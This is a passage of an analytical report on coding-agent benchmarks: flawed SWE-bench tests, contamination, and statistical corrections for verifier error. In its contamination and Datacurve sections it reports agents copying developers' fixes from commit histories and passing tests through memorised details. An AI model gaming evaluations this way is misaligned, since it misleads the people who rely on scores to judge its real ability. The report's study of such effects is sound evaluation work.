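### Correct work that fails

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that looked mainly for the opposite error. OpenAI ran its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

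They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

The tests for Pylint-4551 depend on an unstated detail. Pylint checks Python code, and the issue asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The developer's solution added a function called get_annotation, which the test file imports by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent that gives its function a different name fails even if it solves the problem, because the test file can't load.

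Sympy-18199 is an example of a task whose tests require work that the description doesn't mention. The developer's pull request fixed three separate issues in one function of the SymPy algebra library, and its tests covered all three. The benchmark's task description includes only one of them, that the function misses zero as a solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

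The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them. Unfair tests are bound to be more common among such tasks than in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests probably reject little correct work, but they could still accept wrong work.

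The 82 flawed tasks imply a rough limit on honest scores. An agent that failed them and solved the other 418 would score 83.6%. The limit isn't exact, because a correct solution will sometimes match an unstated requirement by luck. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 14 tasks below the limit, but later models have scored around 95%.

### Looking for false rejects across a whole benchmark

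Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided the selection problem by checking every task, whether or not agents had failed it. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests but not the reference solution. Each model judged whether any reasonable, correct fix would fail the fail-to-pass tests. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models answered yes.

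They first calibrated the two models on 206 tasks with known labels. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that people had found too strict, and 4% of the tasks that people and agents had treated as sound. Most of the labelled tasks were clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The Verified figure is higher than the 16.4% from OpenAI's audit, partly because their standard for flagging a task was lower. They flagged a task if one reasonable solution would fail its tests, even if most programmers would write one that passes. They had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so the rate of false alarms there is unknown.

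The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on Verified and 88% of the others. That might only mean that flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by having Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions didn't support. The unrepaired code still had to fail the looser tests, and the reference solution and patches that had passed before still had to pass. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

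Another pylint task had an unfair test. The issue called for pylint to store its data according to a standard that puts such files in a folder called .local/share, but the test required a different folder, meant for temporary copies. All 30 agents failed the task, though all their patches passed the looser test.

That example also shows why the 61% is an upper limit. The looser test accepts almost any full folder path that includes the name pylint, even one that the issue gives no reason to use. Weaker tests pass more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. To see how much this mattered, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right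 to check.

If all 1,331 patches counted as correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. TRAE would rise from 394 to 439 and live-SWE-agent from 387 to 430, so TRAE would keep its lead. The reversal under SWE-ABS therefore came from false accepts alone. Live-SWE-agent would still lead with both corrections applied, since adding the newly passed patches to the strengthened scores gives it 370 tasks and TRAE 356. These totals are rough because the patches that passed the looser tests were not also run through SWE-ABS.

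These results are hard to reconcile with METR's, in which maintainers found acceptable work on only one of the 27 tasks where they reviewed failed changes. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the 1,331 patches are about a third of the 30 agents' failures. Part of the difference arises because maintainers also judge code quality. METR's sample was also small, and some of the 1,331 patches are surely wrong. The true rate of false rejects probably lies between the two studies' results, but neither study is enough to determine where.

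### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, it published an audit of that benchmark too. This time OpenAI started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

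| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Method | AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision | Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and escalated disagreements |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% of the benchmark | 9.4% |

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The four main types of flaw were tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced, descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

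This estimate is much closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% was, because the filter covered every task. It may still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag. The engineers also saw the filter's analysis, although only after forming their own view, so the two reviews weren't fully independent. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't easily check the result or rescore old runs without the broken tasks.

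The totals alone show that agents were passing broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes, or 8 points of the score, must have come from broken tasks. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, only 482 were sound, and at least 105 passes, or 14 points, came from broken tasks. These are minimums because they assume that the model solved every sound task.

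The 8 to 14 points are part of the final score, and subtracting them from the 57-point gain would be wrong because the earlier model, which scored 23.3%, may also have passed some broken tasks. The same totals give a lower limit for the gain on sound tasks. In the worst case for real progress, all of the earlier model's 170 passes were on sound tasks, and the later model passed every broken task. By the agents' count, the later model would still have passed 387 of 531 sound tasks, a gain of 41 points on those tasks. By the engineers' count, the gain would be 35 points. So the broken tasks can't explain most of the rise, though other causes, such as a better harness or prior knowledge of the solutions, could have contributed to the gain on sound tasks.

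### How agents pass broken tasks

Tests that check too little can explain only some of the model's passes on broken tasks, even though this flaw makes a task easier to pass. By the agents' count, about 30 tasks had this flaw, and the model passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, about 69 tasks had it, and the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it also passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose flaws should make correct work more likely to fail.

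Some of those passes were probably good guesses. When a description leaves a detail open, an agent may make the same choice as the original developer, especially if the surrounding code follows a clear convention. In their calibration, Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests required details the description didn't specify, such as an exact error message or list order. Nearly all the leading agents passed them anyway. An agent that guesses well has a useful skill, since developers also leave many details out.

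Guessing is a less likely explanation when the detail is arbitrary. The test for django-14725 requires a new setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning correctly included the possibility that edit_only had been added around Django 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

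### Solutions seen in training

Companies train language models on public text and code, and SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the training data can include a task's issue, the developer's solution and even the hidden tests. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has seen a solution may reproduce it, or may remember only one name that the tests require.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and could vary its approach over up to 15 turns. One model grader judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced either the developer's fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini stated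 the developer's new rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

Contamination can raise an agent's score without any improvement in its programming. Suppose that an old agent and a new one each solve 380 of the 418 sound tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The old agent passes 5 of the 82 flawed tasks by luck, while the new one has memorized enough to pass 31. The score rises from 77.0% to 82.2%, a gain of 5.2 points, although the new agent is no better at any task it hasn't seen.

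The real figures are of a similar size. The best score rose by 30 tasks in six months, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible tasks. This doesn't prove that contamination produced the gain, because earlier models may have passed many of the same tasks and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the details. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much a model saw in training. It also reported evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but didn't quantify the effect.

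In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete solution. By April, however, OpenAI was adding a note about evidence of memorization to its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, according to Ganhotra. Anthropic likewise disclosed in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

An agent can also find the solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. An evaluator can prevent this by removing the later history from the agent's copy of the project, but no similar step can remove what a model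 learned in training.

Wu and colleagues stress that contamination and weak tests are separate faults, because a new task can have poor tests and a model can memorise the answer to a task with excellent ones. Better tests therefore don't prevent contamination, but they can reduce its effect. If a test requires a name that nobody could work out, remembering the solution may be the only reliable way to pass, so repairing the test removes much of the advantage of having seen it.

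Tasks written after a model's training are a more direct remedy, but they make gains harder to interpret, because a model may score lower on a new benchmark than on an old one if the new tasks are harder. Aggarwal and Hu propose a check that keeps the tasks the same. Evaluators would ask models to supply the unstated details that the tests require, once with only the issue and once with the project's code as well. A model that can supply a detail only when it sees the code probably inferred it from the code. If it can supply an arbitrary name from the issue alone, it probably remembers the name. Comparing models by release date would show whether such recall is growing.

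## Correcting a gain for verifier error

The audits of SWE-bench Verified found errors by regrading thousands of patches. An evaluator with less time can check a sample of the verdicts, estimate how often the verifier passes incorrect patches and rejects correct ones, and use those rates to calculate what the score would have been without the errors. Epidemiologists have long used this method to correct for errors in medical tests. The calculation also shows when verifier errors shrink a measured gain and when they produce a false one.

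### From the true success rate to the score

The model has four quantities:

- p, the true success rate, is the share of attempts that are correct.
- a, the false accept rate, is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes.
- r, the false reject rate, is the share of correct attempts that the verifier fails.
- q, the score, is the share of all attempts that the verifier passes.

The passes consist of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, p(1 − r), and wrong attempts that it also accepts, (1 − p)a. So:

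q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the verifier passes 10% of wrong attempts (a = 0.10) and rejects 20% of right ones (r = 0.20). An agent that gets 50 of 100 attempts right scores 45%, because the verifier passes 40 of the right attempts and 5 of the wrong ones. A newer agent that gets 60 right scores 52%, because the verifier passes 48 of the right attempts and 4 of the wrong ones. The true gain is 10 points, but the measured gain is 7.

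The same equation can be written as q = a + (1 − a − r)p, which is a straight line. An agent that got everything wrong would score 10%, and one that got everything right would score 80%. The verifier squeezes a true range of 100 points into 70, so every gain shrinks in the same proportion:

measured gain = (1 − a − r) × true gain

Statisticians call the factor 1 − a − r Youden's index. It is the pass rate for correct work minus the pass rate for wrong work. A perfect verifier has an index of 1, and a verifier that passes correct and wrong work at the same rate has an index of 0.

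Constant errors always shrink a gain, but they can push a single score either way. The two kinds of error cancel out when p equals a/(a + r), which is 33% in this example. The score is too high below that point and too low above it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. It overstates any success rate below 75% and understates any above 75%. A verifier with constant error rates can therefore overstate the scores of early agents on a benchmark and understate those of later ones.

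### When the error rates differ between agents

Now suppose that the newer agent is no better than the older one, but its mistakes are harder for the tests to catch. Both agents get 50% of attempts right and r stays at 0.20, while a rises from 0.10 to 0.20. In 100 attempts by each agent, the verifier passes 10 of the newer agent's 50 wrong attempts, compared with 5 of the older agent's, so the score rises from 45% to 50%.

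The general formula has a separate term for each kind of error:

measured gain = (1 − a − r) × true gain + (1 − p) × (rise in a) − p × (rise in r)

Here a and r are the older agent's rates, and p is the newer agent's true success rate. A real gain can also disappear under this formula. If the true success rate rises from 50% to 60% while r rises from 0.20 to about 0.32, the score stays the same. That could happen if the newer agent solved problems in ways the original developers hadn't thought of and the tests accepted only the developers' approach.

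As agents improve, false rejects affect their scores more and false accepts affect them less. When an agent gets 80% of attempts right, a 5-point rise in its false accept rate adds 1 point to its score, but a 5-point rise in its false reject rate subtracts 4. False rejects therefore distort comparisons between high-scoring agents more than false accepts do, unless the agents' false accept rates differ much more than their false reject rates.

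### Working back to the true rate

If an evaluator knows a and r, solving the equation for p gives the true success rate:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. A score of 45% becomes (0.45 − 0.10)/0.70, or 50%, and a score of 52% becomes 60%. METR's division by 68% in its maintainer study is the special case where a is 0 and r is 0.32.

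The formula becomes less reliable as a + r approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero and it magnifies small errors in q, a and r. When a + r equals 1, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. At that point, an agent's score doesn't depend on its ability. For example, a verifier that passes 40% of wrong attempts and fails 60% of correct ones passes 40% of all attempts, so every agent scores about 40%.

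*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a verifier from the task description and starting environment, without seeing the reference solution or the official tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If they accepted other correct work at the same rate, their Youden's index could be no higher than 0.45, and measured gains would be less than half the true gains.

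### The price in certainty

The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate a and r from a limited number of labels. For large samples, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)²

The first term comes from the n attempts that only the verifier has graded. The other two come from the labelled attempts, of which m₀ are wrong and m₁ are correct. The formula divides all three by the square of Youden's index, so an index of 0.5 quadruples the variance.

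If the verifier has graded 500 attempts by the agent that scores 45% with a true rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin is ±4.4 points. This gives a range of about 41% to 49%, which excludes the true rate. With 100 wrong and 100 correct attempts labelled, the corrected figure is 50%, with a margin of ±9.4 points.

For a gain, the uncertainty is larger still. The measured rise from 45% to 52% has a margin of ±6.2 points, so it looks statistically significant. If the evaluator labels 200 attempts for each agent and corrects each score separately, the estimate becomes 10 points, plus or minus 13.5, and no longer rules out zero. (These margins treat the two sets of runs as independent. Running both agents on the same tasks usually narrows them.)

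An evaluator who assumes that both agents have the same error rates needs only one set of 200 labels, and the margin falls to ±8.9 points. However, the evaluator can't check that assumption with a single set of labels.

### What happens when agents share a correction

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on questions with known answers. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions and explained their reasoning. A third model, Mistral Large, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. On 717 biology questions, a third of which served as the labelled sample, Gemma was truly the better model by 4.8 points. The methods gave very different answers:

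| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct reasoning but only about 1% of Qwen's, which was enough to reverse the comparison. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates made the reversed gap 2.6 times as large, because using the same error rates for two agents amounts to dividing the measured gap between them by Youden's index, here 0.38.

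Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. For Gemma, a + r was about 0.91, and the interval for its corrected score ran from 0% to 100%. The last method in the table, explained below, identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true difference.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate Youden's index for each agent, along with the difference between the two indices and its margin of error. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both agents, but the lack of one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two indices were not significantly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

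This judge accepted more than 60% of wrong biology reasoning, which makes it a far worse grader than most test suites, and it graded no code. But the arithmetic is the same for any pass/fail verifier, and a smaller difference in error rates would be enough to reverse a smaller gap.

### Measuring the error rates

The simplest design is to draw attempts at random and have engineers label them correct or wrong without seeing the verifier's verdict. The share of correct attempts that the verifier rejected estimates r, and the share of wrong attempts that it accepted estimates a. Either estimate will be imprecise if its group is small. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a sample of 200 will contain only about 20 wrong attempts from which to estimate a.

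A common alternative is to sample by verdict, labelling perhaps 100 passes and 100 failures. This gives two different quantities: the share of passes that are wrong and the share of failures that are correct. The corrected success rate is then:

p = q × (share of passes that are correct) + (1 − q) × (share of failures that are correct)

In the running example, the engineers would find about 89 of the 100 passes and 18 of the 100 failures to be correct. The estimated share of correct attempts is then 0.45 × 0.89 + 0.55 × 0.18, or 50%. This calculation doesn't divide by Youden's index, so the estimate stays stable even with a poor verifier. The same figures also give a, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes, and r, the share of correct attempts that it fails.

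These shares depend on how good the agent is, so they have to be estimated from new labels for each agent, even if a and r never change. In the example, 11% of the older agent's passes are wrong, compared with 8% of the newer agent's. An evaluator who applied the older agent's shares to the newer agent's score of 52% would estimate its true rate as 55% instead of 60%, and would find only half of the real gain.

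The sample within each group has to be random. If engineers look only at failures that seem unfair, they will find a high rate of false rejects, just as OpenAI found many flawed tests among the tasks that o3 kept failing. Attempts should also come from as many tasks as possible. A test that requires an unstated function name will repeatedly fail attempts wrongly, so labeling ten attempts at one task may reveal little more than labeling one. For the same money, labeling 90 attempts at 90 tasks usually reveals more about the benchmark than labeling 90 attempts at 30 tasks.

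The labels need to be more accurate than the verdicts they are used to check. Before its engineers reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI trained them on the benchmark's goals, the types of flaw and the difficult cases, and required them to base each label on concrete evidence. Those engineers labelled tasks, but the same preparation would suit reviewers who label attempts. Hiding which agent wrote the code also matters, because a reviewer who expects more of one agent could introduce a false difference in error rates.

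*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a verifier audit with the counts needed to see what each error rate is a share of and to work out its uncertainty. People who couldn't see the verifier's verdicts judged 200 outputs and found 100 valid. The verifier rejected two of the valid outputs and accepted two of the invalid ones, so both error rates were 2%. Two errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The outputs also had predefined labels, which agreed with the human judgements on 196 of the 200, the same number as the verifier, so they would have been an equally fallible reference for checking it.

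### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from statistics, also combines a few trusted labels with many automatic verdicts. It estimates how far off the verifier's score is overall, rather than estimating two error rates. Suppose engineers label 200 random attempts and find 100 correct, while the verifier passes 90. The verifier's score on that sample is 5 points too low, so the evaluator adds 5 points to the verifier's 45% score on the other 500 attempts.

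A tuned version gives the verifier only as much weight as it deserves:

p = (share correct in the labelled sample) + λ × (score on the other attempts − score on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses the labels alone. The best value depends on how well the verdicts correlate with the labels and on the sizes of the two samples. It is about 0.5 in this example and falls towards 0 when the verifier is useless. In that case the estimate is no worse than one from the labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes very unstable.

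Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for pass/fail grading. They proved that, in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that the tuned version matches the most precise estimator they derived. Their formulas give these results for the running example, with 500 attempts that only the verifier has graded and 200 more that engineers have also labelled:

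| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncorrected | 45% | ±4.4 |
| Engineers' labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±9.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±5.6 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the verifier and using only the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a verifier must be for Rogan–Gladen to beat the labels alone. If its false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, even in the most favourable case of unlimited verdicts and a true success rate of 50%. None of the seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the requirement on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

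Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that its labels can come from attempts other than the ones being scored. Prediction-powered inference needs labelled attempts that resemble the scored ones, including in the proportion that are correct. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled sets in which that proportion ranged from 25% to 75%, while the true rate on the test stayed at 50%. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. An evaluator with an old set of labels and good evidence that a and r are stable could therefore use it. An evaluator who can label each new agent's work would do better with prediction-powered inference or sampling by verdict, which both have a margin of about ±5.6 in this example.

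### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best-known error rates for a coding benchmark come from an audit that Datacurve published in May 2026 with the launch of DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, the company drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's verifier had a false-accept rate of 8.5%, a false-reject rate of 24% and an overall error rate of about 32%.

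The benchmark's verifiers most likely passed wrong work on 8.5% of all attempts and failed correct work on 24% of all attempts. VentureBeat wrote that the verifiers rejected correct implementations 24% of the time, which would make 24% the false reject rate, r. But if 8.5% and 24% were the rates a and r, the overall share of wrong verdicts, p × r + (1 − p) × a, would be a weighted average of the two and lie between them. The overall figure is 32%, which is almost exactly their sum.

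The correction depends heavily on which reading is right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 45% of the attempts passed:

| | If the figures are error rates | If they are shares of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate, a | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| False reject rate, r | 24% | 39.7% |
| Attempts with a wrong verdict | 17% | 32.5% |
| True success rate | 54% | 60.5% |
| Youden's index | 0.68 | 0.39 |
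| True gain behind a measured gain of 10 points | 15 points | 26 points |

Under the second reading, the true success rate is the 45% that passed, minus the 8.5% that passed wrongly, plus the 24% that failed wrongly, or 60.5%. The readings give success rates that differ by 6.5 points and gains that differ by 11 points.

Neither gain in the last row is a reliable estimate, because both assume that every agent has the same error rates. If the false reject rate were 24% for every agent, a perfect agent would score only 76%, and at 39.7% it would score about 60%. But the best reported score on the benchmark's public tasks is 80.3%, so applying Datacurve's error rates to that agent would give a true success rate above 100%. Either the 30 tasks were worse than average or the top agent had a lower false reject rate than the agents in the audit. For example, it may have been better at guessing unstated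 requirements, or it may have remembered them.

The audit's effective sample is also smaller than its 900 attempts. If errors were independent, the 24% would have a margin of about ±3 points. If each faulty test affected every attempt at its task equally, the audit would amount to 30 observations and the margin would be about ±15 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. OpenAI later found that 27% to 34% of the public tasks were broken, which makes a high rate of false rejects plausible, though these are shares of tasks rather than attempts.

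The trusted labels came from a model, so the audit measured disagreement between two automated graders. The same judge disagreed with DeepSWE's verifiers far less often than with SWE-Bench Pro's, putting their false accepts at 0.3% and false rejects at 1.1%. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't often make random mistakes, since those would have appeared on both benchmarks. The judge could still apply the same standard of correctness as DeepSWE's verifiers, or handle the ambiguities of SWE-Bench Pro poorly.

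Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells coding data to AI companies and the audit promoted its benchmark over a competitor's. But it published its tasks, the agents' full runs and its grading software, so others can check its work.

In the audit, some passes came from agents that had copied the developer's fix from the project's commit history. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this on more than 12% of their reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The copied code works, so neither testing it nor reviewing the patch alone would reveal a problem. If success means solving the problem unaided, these passes are false accepts, and they raised the two Claude scores by over 12 points but not the GPT scores. An evaluator has to define success before labelling any attempts, because the definition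 determines both p and a.

### Outside checks on DeepSWE

DeepSWE's error rates came from Datacurve, the company that built it, and outsiders soon began checking them. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own verifier. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some outside software had changed since Datacurve built the environments.

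Four tasks out of 113 is 3.5%, compared with Datacurve's 1.1% of attempts. The two findings are compatible, since a random draw of 30 tasks would include none of the four about 29% of the time. Kim's check costs less than a dollar and needs no labels, but it can find only false rejects, and only when the verifier rejects the developer's own solution.

In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests from some tasks, fixed problems caused by changes in outside software, and moved grading to a separate, clean environment. The scores of the ten configurations run on both versions changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fell from 70% to 67%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, so the gap between them shrank from 42 points to 30. The repairs to the tests may explain only part of these changes, because the agents' working environment also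 changed and scores vary from run to run.

In November, Zhang and colleagues looked for the opposite error by removing one piece from reference solutions, producing patches that should fail. On 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks they checked, the verifier still gave the incomplete patch full marks. That share is much higher than Datacurve's 0.3%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Datacurve measured how often agents' attempts had actually passed with wrong work. Zhang and colleagues counted tasks on which the verifier would miss a particular omission, and such an omission affects scores only if agents make it.

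Datacurve found, however, that when Claude models missed a stated requirement on DeepSWE, about two-thirds of the time they had implemented one of two parallel features and omitted the other. If a verifier checks only the implemented feature, the incomplete patch passes. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator could sample each agent's passing patches on the 36 tasks and have engineers check them for the parts that the tests don't cover.

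## Building and calibrating rubrics and model graders

Better tests could catch the features missing from DeepSWE's incomplete patches, but no test of behaviour can find faults that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a helper called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each multi-line warning and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later made LOG_WARNING write to a file, each of these warnings would be split between the file and the screen. Using the helper for the whole message was a mandatory criterion in the task's rubric, so the patch failed.

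A rubric can also be used when nobody can run tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company comparing agents on its own code may have no tests for a task, or no working environment to run them in. A rubric also records which requirements a patch missed.

FrontierCode still uses tests wherever they are enough to grade the work, and it checks some aspects of quality automatically. The grading software checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines. A language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because a function has a different name.

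### One change under three rubrics

Suppose an online shop wants a button that lets staff download all orders as a spreadsheet. An older agent writes version A, which is tidy, tested and documented, but lets anyone with the web address download the customers' data. A newer agent writes version B, which restricts the download to staff but ignores the project's style and leaves out the documentation.

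| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every order | 3 | Met | Met |
| Handles commas in customers' names | 2 | Met | Met |
| Only staff can download the file | 3 | Missed | Met |
| Includes tests | 1 | Met | Met |
| Follows the project's style | 1 | Met | Missed |
| Updates the documentation | 1 | Met | Missed |

The same six verdicts on each version can produce a loss, a small gain or a huge one:

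| Rubric | Version A | Version B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria count equally | 83.3% | 66.7% | −16.7 |
| Weights of 1 to 3 | 72.7% | 81.8% | 9.1 |
| Same weights, staff-only access mandatory | 0% | 81.8% | 81.8 |

Each extra criterion on a topic gives that topic more weight. If the equal-weight rubric split documentation into three items (a user guide, a change log and code comments), version A would score 87.5% and version B 50%, so the loss would more than double even though neither version had changed.

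A mandatory criterion has the largest effect because missing it removes credit for everything else. ExpertCrowd-SWE, the benchmark of engineer-written tasks described by Pigott, uses a milder rule: it caps the score of a change that lacks something essential and gives zero only to changes that nobody should merge. If missing the access rule capped the score at 50%, version B's lead would be 31.8 points.

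Evaluators who want a pass rate also have to choose a threshold. Under the weighted rubric, both versions pass at 70%, only version B passes at 80%, and neither passes at 90%. The pass rate reflects the newer agent's improvement only if the threshold falls between the two scores.

A percentage threshold is a poor choice when a single failure proves that the work is wrong. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own benchmark, ReviveBench, in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. One task was to write a program that converts circuit descriptions into netlists, which are lists of components and their connections. The verifier tried 13 designs and gave full marks if at least 90% passed, so a program could earn full marks with 12 even when the verifier had proved that the other circuit gave a wrong output.

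FrontierCode publishes both a score and a pass rate, which is the share of solutions that meet every mandatory criterion. Because the other solutions score zero, the average score is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the solutions that passed. If 40% of solutions pass and those average 80%, the overall score is 32%. It would rise to 36% if the pass rate reached 45%, or if the passing solutions became tidier and averaged 90%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the score, so readers can't tell from the chart whether more solutions passed or the passing ones got better.

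### When a few tasks decide the total

Once every task has a score, the evaluator has to combine them. Most benchmarks take an ordinary average, but Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined one that doesn't. They compared two benchmarks in which agents try to make existing code run faster. GSO, with 102 tasks, counts a success when a correct patch is at least as fast as the developers' own. SWE-fficiency, with 498 tasks, expresses the speed of each patch as a fraction of the speed of the developers' version, s, and takes the harmonic mean of the fractions:

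score = N / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_N)

This amounts to comparing total running times. If every task took one minute with the developers' code, the score would be 498 minutes divided by the total time with the agent's code. A patch that runs twice as fast as the developers' saves half a minute, but one that runs at a thousandth of the speed adds 999 minutes. SWE-fficiency treats any slower patch as running at a thousandth of the speed, so one patch can add at most 999 minutes. It scores a failed patch as if the agent had left the slow original code unchanged.

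An agent that matches the developers on 496 tasks and gets the lowest fraction on the other two scores 0.20. If it matches the developers on one of those two as well, its score rises to 0.33. If it instead makes its code twice as fast on 100 of the 496, its score is still 0.20 after rounding.

The real results are similarly lopsided. For each of the eight agents that appear on both leaderboards, the worst ten SWE-fficiency tasks supplied between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum in the denominator. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a minimum fraction of 0.5, so that no task could add more than one extra minute. For two model upgrades, this changed a loss into a gain:

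| Upgrade | GSO | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
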